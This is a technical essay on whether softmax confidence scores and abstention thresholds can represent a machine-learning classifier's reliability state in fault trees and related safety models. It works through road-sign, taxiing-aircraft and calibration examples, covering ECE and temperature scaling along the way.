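# Confidence Scores and Abstention as Indicators of the Reliability State of a Machine-Learning Component

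## Fault trees, classifiers and the missing label at run time

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as camera images, into classes. Machine-learning classifiers also produce a confidence score, a number computed from the model and the input that should rise with the chance that the output is right. Engineers can use the score for abstention, which means withholding an output when its score falls below a threshold. Scores and abstentions are easy to obtain, and engineers who build a classifier into a car, an aircraft or a medical device could also use them as signs of whether the component is currently working properly. In a risk model, they would then indicate the component's reliability state, a condition such as nominal, degraded or failed to which the risk model assigns a probability. Whether they can do so depends on how risk models use these states, and the fault tree is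 one of the most widely used risk models in safety work.

### Events and gates

A fault tree is a diagram of how failures combine. The top event is the system failure under study, and the basic events at the bottom are failures that the analyst does not break down further. Gates connect the basic events to the top event. An AND gate's output occurs only if all its inputs occur, and an OR gate's output occurs if at least one of them does. Engineers first used the method in 1961, on a missile launch control system (Jahanian, 2025, *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*). The US aviation and nuclear regulators now require fault trees, according to *PFL* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2023), which also names the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262.

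Probabilities travel up the tree by two rules:

$$\Pr(A \text{ and } B) = \Pr(A)\cdot\Pr(B \mid A)$$

$$\Pr(A \text{ or } B) = \Pr(A) + \Pr(B) - \Pr(A \text{ and } B)$$

If A and B are independent, the AND rule reduces to multiplying their probabilities. Jahanian works through a protective system that can detect a hazard by either of two sensing paths and contain it with either of two valves. Each valve has a probability of about 0.0066 of being out of action when the hazard arrives, so both are out with probability 0.0066 squared, about 0.000043. The whole system fails with probability 0.000045. The pair of valves therefore accounts for about 95% of the total, so the engineer knows to spend money on the valves first.

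The 0.0066 comes from a failure rate of 1.5 per million hours and a proof test once a year. A stuck valve goes unnoticed until someone tests it, so the formula averages over the time it may have been stuck. Fault trees therefore already handle hidden failures, as long as a test eventually reveals them.

### A part that is right and wrong within the same minute

Nicoletti and colleagues use a formal definition in which a basic event takes the value 1 if the component has failed and 0 if it is operational. This definition suits a valve but fits a classifier poorly, as an aviation example shows.

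Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, puts a neural network into a fault tree. The network looks for No Entry signs while an aircraft taxies, and an emergency braking system warns the crew on the strength of what it finds. Failure to detect a sign is a basic event with a permitted probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. Pai notes that this departs from conventional practice, since the event represents insufficient performance and the usual guidance admits only hardware failures. The justification is that a network has a failure probability too, in the sense of a long-run frequency:

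$$\Pr(f(x) \neq y) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

Here f(x) is the network's output on input x, y is the right answer, and the indicator **1** equals 1 when the output is wrong and 0 otherwise. The network always produces the same output for the same image, so the only randomness is in which images come from the runway. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, also measure a classifier's reliability as the probability of misclassification per random input. They insist that the assessment include the operational profile, which describes how the system will be used and therefore which inputs it will receive.

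A stuck valve stays stuck, but a sign detector can miss one sign in low sun and find the next. If a fault tree counted each miss as a failure, the detector would fail and recover many times in a single trip. The alternative is to enter one long-run error rate, but that rate averages over clear days and fog and is accurate for neither.

The mixture also affects the arithmetic. Pai's system collects twelve successive images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. If misses are independent from image to image, the system meets its target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ even if the network misses up to about 12% of single images. But Pai concedes that successive images are not independent, because they show nearly the same scene. He defends the assumption as a way to set requirements and adds that engineers must verify the finished component on real, correlated sequences. At the other extreme,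 if the network either detected a sign in all twelve images or missed it in all twelve, a network that misses one image in ten would miss one sign in ten, 500 times the target. One would expect misses to cluster in this way in a component that is sometimes in a worse condition than usual.

Safety engineering and machine learning also use conflicting vocabulary here. Safety engineers speak of a failure when a system no longer performs its intended function, and they call the presumed cause a fault. In learning theory, "error" means the distance between the function a model has learned and the one it should have learned. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by specialists from the aircraft, railway and car industries, points out this difference in usage. For a classifier in operation, the most useful definition of an error is a wrong output,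 which becomes a system failure only if something downstream acts on it.

### Components with more than two states

Long before neural networks, reliability engineers dealt with components that "works" and "failed" could not fully describe. An electrical component, for example, may work, fail open or fail short, and the two failures can have opposite effects on safety. According to *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis* (2013), an analyst using a standard fault tree has to enter the two failures as separate binary events and add a nonstandard exclusive-or gate, because the component cannot fail both ways at once. It is simpler to let one component take several values. Pai's detector also has two mutually exclusive malfunctions, a missed sign and a false alarm.

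Hardware also wears out by degrees, and fault maintenance trees model this. *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking of Smart Building Maintenance using Fault Maintenance Trees* (Cauchi, Hoque and colleagues, 2018) applies them to a heating and ventilation system. Each basic event becomes a chain of discrete levels, and the paper's illustration has four: new, two intermediate levels and failed. The component drops one level after a certain time. Cleaning raises it by one level, and replacement returns it to new. Inspections take place at fixed intervals and trigger a repair if they find the component at an intermediate level. The model is a continuous-time Markov chain, in which the component jumps from state to state at known rates, so the probability of each level at any moment can be calculated.

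The same levels would be useful for a classifier: nominal on a clear day, degraded in fog, and failed with mud on the lens. But a classifier is harder to inspect than a filter, whose level a technician can determine by opening the duct and looking.

Fuzzy fault trees apply degrees to failure probabilities rather than to component states. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (Dang, Peterseim and colleagues, 2025) represents the failure probability of a basic event as a fuzzy number, which assigns each candidate value a degree of trust between 0 and 1, and carries these degrees up to the top event. The component still either works or fails, and the fuzziness expresses the analyst's doubt about how probable the failure is.

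### From an image to a probability

The number that comes closest to an inspection reading is one that a classifier already produces. Suppose a network has to tell K kinds of road sign apart. It passes the pixels of the image through many layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, whose weights training has fixed, and the last layer delivers K numbers, one per class. These are the logits, written z₁ to z_K. A logit can be any real number, positive or negative, and has no meaning taken singly. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

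$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier outputs the class with the largest p. This largest p, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), is the usual confidence score.

Suppose a traffic-sign classifier has three classes, stop, yield and no entry, and outputs logits of 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7, so the softmax probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The output is "stop" with a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 0.84. Logits of 14, 12 and 11 would give the same result, since softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Because the probabilities must add up to 1 over the three classes, a photograph of an advertising poster also receives a distribution over stop, yield and no entry.

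If the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its observed accuracy, outputs with an MSP of 0.84 are right about 84 times in 100. More important here, the MSP is computed only from the image and the weights, without the right answer.

### The missing label

The failure probability above includes the right answer, y, which the indicator compares with the output. Before deployment, developers can estimate the sum by collecting images, having people label them, and calculating the share of wrong outputs. On the road, nobody supplies y. If the car had a reliable source of right answers, it would use that instead of the classifier. In Pai's mathematical terms, the true function from inputs to outputs exists but is usually unknown.

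A state such as "degraded, meaning accuracy below 90%" is therefore well defined but can't be observed while the component runs. The operator can store images and have people label a sample afterwards, which is the closest equivalent to the valve's yearly test. But this measures accuracy over a past period, such as the previous month. The result comes too late to help with the sign now in front of the car, and the weather may have changed since the images were taken.

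The accuracy measured before deployment does not necessarily carry over to operation either. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) finds that learned components have significant error rates, partly because sensors capture the world incompletely and partly because the components are statistical by nature. It also finds that their validity depends on assumptions that engineers cannot check before deployment, above all that the training data vary in every way that novel inputs will.

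In a failure mode and effects analysis, engineers score each way of failing for how often it occurs, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) scores a faulty prediction from a non-robust model 3 for occurrence, 8 for severity and 10 for detection, a product of 240, compared with 5 for a faulty prediction from a hardware failure. The detection score contributes most to the 240. To compensate, the paper's fault tree adds a second check by physicians. An AND gate joins the faulty output to the physicians' failure to recognise it, so a patient receives the wrong treatment only if both occur.

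If no physician checks the classifier's output, the second input of that gate must come from something else that works without the label. Three substitutes are practical enough to consider seriously: the classifier's softmax confidence, the disagreement among the members of an ensemble (several models trained for the same task and run on the same input), and abstention. The first two are familiar measures of uncertainty. The National Academies recommend ensembles, among other methods, for estimating the uncertainty that comes from too little data, and treat a classifier's output probabilities as estimates of the uncertainty that comes from noise in the measurements and labels. Abstention requires a score and a threshold, but it suits a risk model because it is a discrete event that can be counted.

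### A sign classifier in numbers

Suppose a classifier reads road signs under normal conditions and produces 10,000 outputs, of which 9,500 are right and 500 are wrong. The system accepts an output if its MSP is at or above a threshold, and the car acts on it. The system rejects all other outputs, and for those the car falls back on something else, perhaps a map or the driver. Afterwards, people label all 10,000 images and sort the outputs into four cells, according to whether each was right or wrong and accepted or rejected.

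| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 8,600 | 100 | 8,700 |
| Rejected | 900 | 400 | 1,300 |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

Coverage, the share of inputs on which the classifier does not abstain, is 8,700 out of 10,000, or 87%. Selective risk, the error rate among accepted outputs, is 100 out of 8,700, or 1.15%. The accepted-error rate is the same 100 wrong outputs divided by all 10,000 inputs, or 1%. The threshold rejects 400 of the 500 errors, or 80%.

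On these figures abstention looks useful, because it reduces the share of signs for which the car would act on a wrong reading from 5% to 1%. But it also rejects 900 correct readings, more than two for each error it catches. Only 400 of the 1,300 rejected outputs (31%) are errors, so a rejected output is still more likely to be right than wrong.

For a fault tree whose basic event is "the car acts on a wrong reading of a sign", the number to enter is the accepted-error rate of 1% per sign. The AND rule gives this rate as the probability of a wrong output, 0.05, times the probability that a wrong output passes the threshold, 100 out of 500, or 0.2. The second probability must be conditional on the output being wrong. An analyst who treated error and acceptance as independent would multiply 0.05 by the coverage of 0.87 and get 4.35%, more than four times the correct rate. The accepted-error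 rate also equals the selective risk of 1.15% times the coverage of 0.87. Entering selective risk alone would overstate the rate slightly here, and greatly for a classifier that abstains most of the time.

The 1,300 rejections belong in a different part of the fault tree, under loss of the sign-reading function, and how dangerous they are depends on the fallback. While driving, the car can count only the 8,700 acceptances and the 1,300 rejections. Splitting each group into right and wrong requires labels, which people added afterwards, so in service the car cannot distinguish the 100 accepted errors from the 8,600 correct readings.

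## What makes a flag on an output a reliability state

A threshold on the confidence score flags a single output, whereas a fault tree needs the condition of the component that produced it. The word "degraded" can refer to either a doubtful output or a component that errs more often than it should. In the sign classifier example, the classifier worked normally throughout, yet the car rejected 1,300 of its 10,000 outputs, and 900 of those rejected outputs were correct.

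### A doubtful output and a worse component

Suppose a branch hides part of a speed limit sign, so that the visible strokes fit both a 3 and an 8. The classifier outputs "30" with an MSP of 0.5 and gives "80" nearly the same probability, so the car rejects the output. A person would hesitate over this image too, and the classifier reads the next sign as well as before. An analyst who logged such rejections as degradation would record a degraded component wherever branches hide signs, even though the classifier had not changed.

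Now suppose a city introduces a new type of sign after the developers have trained the classifier. The MSP can still be very high if the new sign resembles one of the classes from training. Say 2% of the signs on the car's route are now of the new type, and the classifier labels each of them "no entry" with an MSP of 0.97, which passes the threshold. The other 98% of signs produce accepted errors at the old rate of 1%, so the accepted-error rate rises to 0.98 × 1% + 2%, or about 3%. The car acts on a wrong reading about three times as often as before, and the share of flagged outputs falls slightly, because coverage rises from 87% to 87.3%.

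*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) lists such causes separately. An ambiguous scene limits what any sensor could reveal, and developers can assess it by distance, lighting and how much of the object is hidden. Model uncertainty concerns what the network has learned, and operational domain uncertainty concerns whether training covered the situations the car now encounters. Czarnecki and Salay interpret a low-confidence pedestrian detection as a sign of a potential weakness in the model, but that interpretation is safe only once someone has ruled out a half-hidden pedestrian. For the operational domain, they propose measuring the frequency of novel inputs, which cannot be determined from a single output.

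*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) distinguishes faulty modules from faulty outputs in a formal model of a self-driving car's perception. It represents modules, such as an obstacle detector, and their outputs as separate nodes in a graph, each with its own failure modes. Finding a faulty output is more useful at run time because it can prevent an accident, while designers and regulators need to know which module is at fault. The paper adds that engineers can rarely measure directly whether a module is failing, so they have to infer it by checking the module's outputs for plausibility and consistency. Inferring the condition of a classifier therefore takes many outputs or inputs, as in SafeML, which compares batches of operating data with the training data.

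### Four conditions

Four conditions must hold before an analyst can enter "accepted" and "rejected", or any other states defined by a score, into a risk model. They all concern the following sum, in which s runs over the states:

$$\Pr(\text{wrong}) = \sum_{s} \Pr(s)\cdot\Pr(\text{wrong} \mid s)$$

For the sign classifier, this gives 0.87 × 0.0115 for accepted outputs plus 0.13 × 0.308 for rejected ones, which adds up to the same 5% as before.

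The state must be *readable*, meaning the system can determine it while running, without knowing the right answer. The car can read "accepted" or "rejected" just by comparing the MSP with a threshold, but it can't read "accuracy below 90%", because measuring accuracy requires labels.

The boundary between the states must be *ordered*, meaning that the probability of error is higher on the side expected to be less reliable. In the example, 31% of the rejected outputs are wrong against 1.15% of the accepted ones, a ratio of about 27. A threshold on a random number would also produce two readable states, but both would have an error rate of 5%, so knowing an output's state would not change its estimated probability of error.

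The states must be *stable*, meaning that the error rate developers measured inside each state still holds in operation. The probability of being in a state can change without harm. If fog raises the share of rejected outputs from 13% to 40%, the car can count the rejections and an analyst can enter the new figure. But the car cannot count errors within a state, so when selective risk rises from 1.15% to 3.4% after the city introduces its new sign, the 1.15% in the fault tree becomes wrong without any visible symptom.

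Finally, the states must be *exhaustive*, so that together they account for all failures. Every output is either accepted or rejected, but an analyst who relabels "accepted" as "nominal" and assigns that state a failure probability of zero leaves out 100 of the 500 errors, which are the ones the car acts on. The states must also cover inputs for which no available class is right, such as the new sign.

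Developers can tell from the design alone whether a state is readable, and they can use one labelled test set to determine whether it is ordered. The other two conditions depend on inputs that nobody has labelled yet.

### A published network with a column for doubt

In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee (2023) propose a safety analysis that represents uncertainty explicitly. They object that fault trees connect cause and effect deterministically and barely account for a system's nominal performance. They instead use a Bayesian network, a diagram whose nodes are random variables and whose arrows run from each variable to those it influences. Each node has a table of probabilities, conditional on the values of the nodes that point to it.

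Their example is a camera with a classifier that recognizes only cars and pedestrians. One node, the ground truth, is the object actually on the road, which is a car with probability 0.6, a pedestrian with 0.3 and an unknown object with 0.1. It points to a second node, perception, whose table follows. The row totals are not in the printed table.

| Object on the road | "car" | "pedestrian" | "car/pedestrian" | "none" | Row total |
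|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 1.0 |
| Pedestrian | 0.005 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 1.0 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The probability that the classifier confuses a car with a pedestrian, or the reverse, is 0.005. The probability of missing an object is nine times as high, at 0.045.

Gansch and Adee use a universe of two planets to explain three kinds of uncertainty. An astronomer who records the planets' positions for long enough can state the chance of finding a planet in a given region. This chance expresses *aleatory* uncertainty, the randomness of a process as the chosen model represents it, and more data will not remove it. The recorded frequencies differ somewhat from the true ones because the observations are finite. This gap is *epistemic* uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that the astronomer is aware of, and it shrinks as observations accumulate.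 If the planets then move in a way that only a third planet can explain, there was also *ontological* uncertainty, because the astronomer's model had left out something relevant altogether.

In the network, the priors 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 express aleatory uncertainty, the "car/pedestrian" column expresses epistemic uncertainty, and the unknown object expresses ontological uncertainty. Engineers reduce epistemic uncertainty by observing the classifier further, and ontological uncertainty by studying the operating environment and extending the model. A list of objects that is complete at release may not stay complete. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, point out that the operating domain can shift over time and bring conditions the designers never considered, such as the new sign.

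These all describe what the analysts know, not a condition of the classifier. The distinction matters most for the "car/pedestrian" column, which looks like the output of a classifier that cannot decide. But Gansch and Adee write, "This state is not an actual output of the classifier." It represents their own uncertainty about how well the perception chain performs. Nothing on board the car can report it, so it is not readable.

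The calculation behind the column comes from evidence theory, also called Dempster-Shafer theory, which lets an analyst assign probability to a set of outcomes without dividing it among them. Patel and Jung (2025), in *Uncertainty Representation in a SOTIF-Related Use Case with Dempster-Shafer Theory*, set out the rules for an application to lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances. If m(B) is the share assigned to the set B, the probability of A lies between two bounds, called belief and plausibility:

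$$\mathrm{Bel}(A) = \sum_{B \subseteq A} m(B) \qquad \mathrm{Pl}(A) = \sum_{B \cap A \neq \emptyset} m(B)$$

In the first row of the table, the chance that the classifier calls a car a pedestrian is between 0.005 and 0.055, because all of the undivided 0.05 might belong to "pedestrian".

The difference between the two readings is largest for unknown objects. On the evidence-theory reading, 0.2 in the bottom row means that the classifier wrongly names one in five unknown objects either "car" or "pedestrian", and the analysts can't say which. With a prior of 0.1, this is 2% of all objects, more than four times the 0.45% that the table shows as outright confusions between cars and pedestrians. An engineer who takes the column for a run-time state of doubt would conclude that the system flags all of these errors and never calls an unknown object "car" or "pedestrian" outright.

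Suppose an engineer makes this mistake, gives the classifier a real "unsure" output and keeps the numbers. The boundary would be ordered on paper. Of the objects named outright, 0.55% would have the wrong name, while 31% of those marked unsure would be unknown objects, for which neither name is right. If unknown objects rose from 10% to 30% of all objects, the 31% would rise to 63% without any change to the table, so the error rate inside the state of doubt is not stable. The error rate for outright names would stay at 0.55% for any share of unknown objects, even nine in ten. That follows entirely from the two zeros, for which Gansch and Adee offer no measurements, since their numbers are only an illustration.

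The row for unknown objects is a further problem for exhaustiveness, because its entries add up to only 0.9. The missing 0.1, which amounts to 1% of all objects, is unexplained and may be a misprint. Evidence theory does not justify the gap, because the shares assigned to all sets of outcomes must add up to 1, and shares that express complete ignorance go to the set of all outcomes, for which the table has no column. If the missing share belonged under "car" or "pedestrian", the share of objects given an outright wrong name would rise from 0.45% to 1.45%.

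### Doubt as a check with measured errors

A risk model can include a confidence check without such assumptions. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyses an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. The system's neural network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading. Păsăreanu and colleagues added a run-time check for patterns of activity inside the network that they had linked to large errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and after a set number of failures in a row it aborts.

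This is a real state of doubt that can be read on board. Of 11,108 test images, 9,125 passed the check. The network classified the heading (straight, left or right) correctly in 70% of all images and 76% of those that passed. By subtraction, it was wrong in 58% of the rejected images and 24% of the passed ones, so outputs that fail the check are less reliable. However, the check caught only about a third of the heading errors. Păsăreanu and colleagues counted the errors among the passed images instead of treating a pass as proof of a correct answer. They entered these error frequencies into a Markov chain model of the moving aircraft to calculate the probability of leaving the taxiway.

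The paper explicitly assumes that the distribution of images stays fixed and that the test images represent it. Its chain also gives every new image the same 17.9% chance of failing the check, regardless of the previous result, so three failures in a row would have a probability of about 0.6%. If fog caused the first failure, the next image would probably fail too, and the system would abort far more often than calculated.

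*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) loosens the assumption of stability by extending the approach with a separate table of error frequencies for each environmental condition. The frequencies can then differ between, say, bright and dark conditions. To use the tables at run time, the system would also need to know which condition it is in, and it could not rely on the classifier's score for that.

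Uncertainty wrappers obtain that information from other measurements. A wrapper is a separate program that runs around a model and estimates how far to trust each output. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) defines the uncertainty of an output as the probability of one named failure mode, here that the output differs from the sign's true class. A decision tree uses factors such as rain, darkness and dirt on the lens to divide the operating conditions into regions within which error rates are similar. An engineer can inspect the tree. Its regions resemble reliability states much more closely than a flag on one image does, because a region such as "heavy rain at night" is a condition in which the component works for some time at a measured error rate.

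Their test used 1,307 series of traffic sign images, each showing a car's approach to one sign, with simulated weather and other defects added. They used one part of the data only to estimate the error rates. These rates hold only if that part resembles actual use, and *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) states the same requirement for wrappers. A separate check estimates whether the model is operating outside its intended scope. For a classifier intended for German roads, for instance, the satellite position shows when the car has left Germany. This check would not detect a new sign inside Germany.

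Groß and colleagues also show why an analyst can't simply add up flags to obtain a state. Multiplying the error probabilities of successive images assumes that the errors are independent, which they aren't here or in Pai's taxiing images. Taking the highest probability avoids overconfidence but ignores the information that repeated readings add.

### Models that describe causes or sets of possibilities

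Some safety models have states for the external causes of doubt but none for doubt itself. Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, built a Bayesian network for a lidar detector with nodes for weather, illumination, road condition, reflections and hidden or cut-off objects. Experts chose the links between nodes, and the probabilities were estimated from about 20,000 labelled instances, mostly from highways near Stuttgart. The network gives a measured rate of missed objects for each combination of conditions and each 20-by-10-metre cell around the vehicle. These states are ordered wherever the conditions affect the miss rate, but not all of them can be read on board. The car can sense rain, but it cannot record that an object was hidden if the detector never found the object.

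Planning systems often represent doubt as a set of possibilities. *PURSS*, a method described in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), gives the car a set of possible worlds that contains the true one with a stated confidence, and an action counts as safe only if it is safe in all of them. In *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026), the set consists of the fewest states whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. With the three-class output of 0.84 for "stop", 0.11 for "yield" and 0.04 for "no entry", a total of 0.9 requires the set {stop, yield}. According to that paper, the set contains the true state with the chosen probability only to the extent that the probabilities are calibrated.

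*Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (2026) covers planning under partial observation, in which a system must act without seeing its exact situation. When the classifier's uncertainty exceeds 0.5, one version of the method ignores the classifier's output and gives every possible state the same probability, so the three signs would each receive one third. This avoids acting on a weak guess. But for an unknown sign, all three possibilities are wrong, and so are both members of the set {stop, yield}. Neither method has a category for unknown objects unless its designers add one.

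Engineers can search for missing conditions during development. Adee, Gansch and colleagues did this for the lidar network in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023). They used a statistical test to find scenes whose detections and misses are improbable under the network. Experts look for a cause in those scenes, such as dense traffic, add it to the network and repeat the test. If fewer scenes stand out, they may keep the new condition. The method needs labels to show which objects the detector missed, so it can make a list of states more complete before release but cannot detect a missing state while the car is driving.

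Antonante and colleagues distinguish the flag from the state. In their model, a failure mode is a hidden variable that is either active or inactive, and a diagnostic test has some probability of failing in each case. Checking whether an uncertainty estimate exceeds a threshold is one such test, for the failure mode "out-of-distribution sample", an input unlike those in training. In these terms, the sign classifier's threshold test detects a wrong output with probability 0.8 and raises a false alarm on a right one with probability 0.095. The flag is then evidence about a state, and the model can represent errors that the test misses.

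Antonante and colleagues assume that designers know the possible failure modes. They regard this as a mild restriction because designers can always add a generic "unknown failure mode" to the list. But adding this entry does not provide the two probabilities that the calculation needs. To estimate how often a confidence test detects unknown signs, engineers need labelled examples of signs that were unknown when they built the test, and they can collect these only in service.

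## What a softmax confidence score measures

The sign classifier sets its flag by comparing the MSP with a threshold, so the flag is only as reliable as the MSP. The softmax function makes the MSP look like a probability by producing positive numbers that add up to 1, but it does not guarantee that the MSP is the probability that the output is right. Any connection between the two has to come from training.

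### How training shapes the score

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss. For n training images this is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_{y_i}(x_i)$$

For the stop sign with logits 4, 2 and 1, the network gives "stop" a probability of 0.84, and the loss is 0.17. If training doubles the logits to 8, 4 and 2, the probability rises to 0.98 and the loss falls to 0.02. The output is "stop" in both cases, so the classifier has become more confident without becoming more accurate.

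The expected cross-entropy loss is lowest exactly when the network's probabilities equal the true probabilities of the classes given the input, a standard result that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues cite in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). But a real network learns from a finite set of images, each with one label. Once it classifies nearly all of them correctly, it can still lower the loss by raising its confidence. Guo and colleagues observed this in a 110-layer ResNet, a common type of image-recognition network. They trained it on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, while its cross-entropy on the same images rose.

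The loss is also computed only on training images, and a standard softmax layer has no output for "none of these". The MSP therefore does not measure whether an input resembles the training data, so a new type of sign can receive 0.97 for "no entry".

### Other scores from the same logits

The same K logits yield several other scores. *Entropy* uses all the class probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

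It is 0 when one class has probability 1, and it reaches its maximum of ln K when all classes are equally probable, so a low entropy means high confidence. The *margin* is the largest class probability minus the second largest. The *maximum logit* is the largest z before the softmax. *Energy* combines all the logits without normalising them, and a lower energy means higher confidence:

$$E = -\ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

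For the logits 4, 2 and 1, the entropy is 0.844 × 0.170 + 0.114 × 2.170 + 0.042 × 3.170, or about 0.52, and the maximum for three classes is 1.10. The exponentials add up to 64.7, so the energy is −ln 64.7, or −4.17. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the MSP, the entropy and the margin unchanged, but the maximum logit rises from 4 to 14 and the energy drops to −14.17. The maximum logit and the energy depend on the overall level of the logits, which the softmax cancels. Researchers have used energy mostly to detect inputs unlike the training data.

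The MSP, the entropy and the margin always put outputs in the same order of certainty when there are two classes, but they can disagree when there are three or more. For example, suppose one output has class probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another has 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. The first is more certain by both MSP and entropy, because its MSP is higher and its entropy is lower. It is less certain by margin, which is 0.01 for the first output and 0.22 for the second. The first output resembles the one for the half-hidden speed limit sign.

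Such disagreements may be rare in practice. To compare scores, researchers often use the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right output receives a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A random score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and measured an AUROC of 0.9230 for the MSP and 0.9233 for entropy. The two scores put the 10,000 test images in practically the same order. This is one network from one training run, but the difference is too small to give an engineer a strong reason to prefer entropy.

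### Calibration and how to measure it

Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, has a formal definition. If Ŷ is the classifier's output, Y the right answer and P̂ the confidence score, a perfectly calibrated classifier satisfies

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

Since hardly any two outputs have exactly the same score, nobody can check this condition directly. Researchers instead sort the outputs into M bins by confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

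$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here B_m is the set of outputs in bin m and n is the number of outputs. Suppose the sign classifier's threshold is 0.9 and its 10,000 labelled outputs fall into bins of width 0.1 as follows, with the lower bins empty.

| MSP | Outputs | Right | Accuracy | Average MSP | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
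| 0.6–0.7 | 400 | 220 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.0040 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 400 | 280 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.0024 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 500 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.0030 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 8,700 | 8,600 | 0.9885 | 0.99 | 0.0015 | 0.0013 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,500 | 0.95 | | | 0.0107 |

The ECE is about 1.1%. The classifier is overconfident in every bin. The largest gap is 10 percentage points, in the lowest bin, but that bin holds only 4% of the outputs. Guo and colleagues also define this largest gap as the maximum calibration error, for use in high-risk applications.

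The ECE has a further weakness for safety work because it measures differences between probabilities, and a risk analyst cares about ratios. In the top bin, the average MSP of 0.99 predicts 87 errors, and the classifier made 100. If the average MSP in that bin had been 0.999, the ECE would still be below 2%, but the scores would predict 9 errors when the classifier made 100. The top bin contains all the accepted outputs, so any mistake in its predicted error rate goes directly into the fault tree.

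Calibration is also an average over all outputs with the same score. Suppose 80% of the outputs with an MSP of 0.90 come from clear days, when 95% of them are right, and 20% come from fog, when 70% are right. Overall, 90% are right, so the classifier is calibrated at this score. Yet it is underconfident on clear days and badly overconfident in fog, the two conditions a risk model would need to separate. If fog became more common, the classifier would no longer be calibrated at this score.

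Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) note in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that the ECE depends on how the researcher draws the bins and is sensitive to small test sets. They therefore also report the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the vector of class probabilities and a vector with 1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere. The Brier score needs no bins and covers all the classes, but it also improves when the classifier becomes more accurate, so it does not measure calibration alone. According to *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025), checking the full set of class probabilities for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, requires so many bins that the ECE cannot be estimated accurately.

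### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair for a miscalibrated classifier divides all its logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature of 2 turns the logits 8, 4 and 2 into 4, 2 and 1, and the maximum softmax probability drops from 0.98 to 0.84. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. As the temperature T grows, the probability of each of the K classes approaches 1/K. The largest logit stays the largest, so the classifier's predictions and accuracy don't change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other linear adjustment of the logits has this property.

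To choose T, developers collect labelled images that the network did not train on and find the value that gives the lowest cross-entropy on them. This is the same loss that made the network overconfident during training. The usual explanation for why it can also correct the overconfidence is that a network with millions of weights can overfit its training images, while fitting a single number carries little risk of overfitting. Mattei and Loureiro consider this explanation incomplete, because theoretical work on simpler models shows that calibration does not worsen steadily as a model gains parameters.

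They also describe a problem with very reliable components. If the classifier makes no error on the calibration images, the loss keeps falling as T approaches 0, and the procedure pushes every MSP towards 1. A classifier that errs once in 1,000 inputs has about a 61% chance of classifying 500 calibration images without error. The developers would then conclude from a small sample that it is never wrong. One remedy is to forbid temperatures below 1, so that scaling can only lower confidence.

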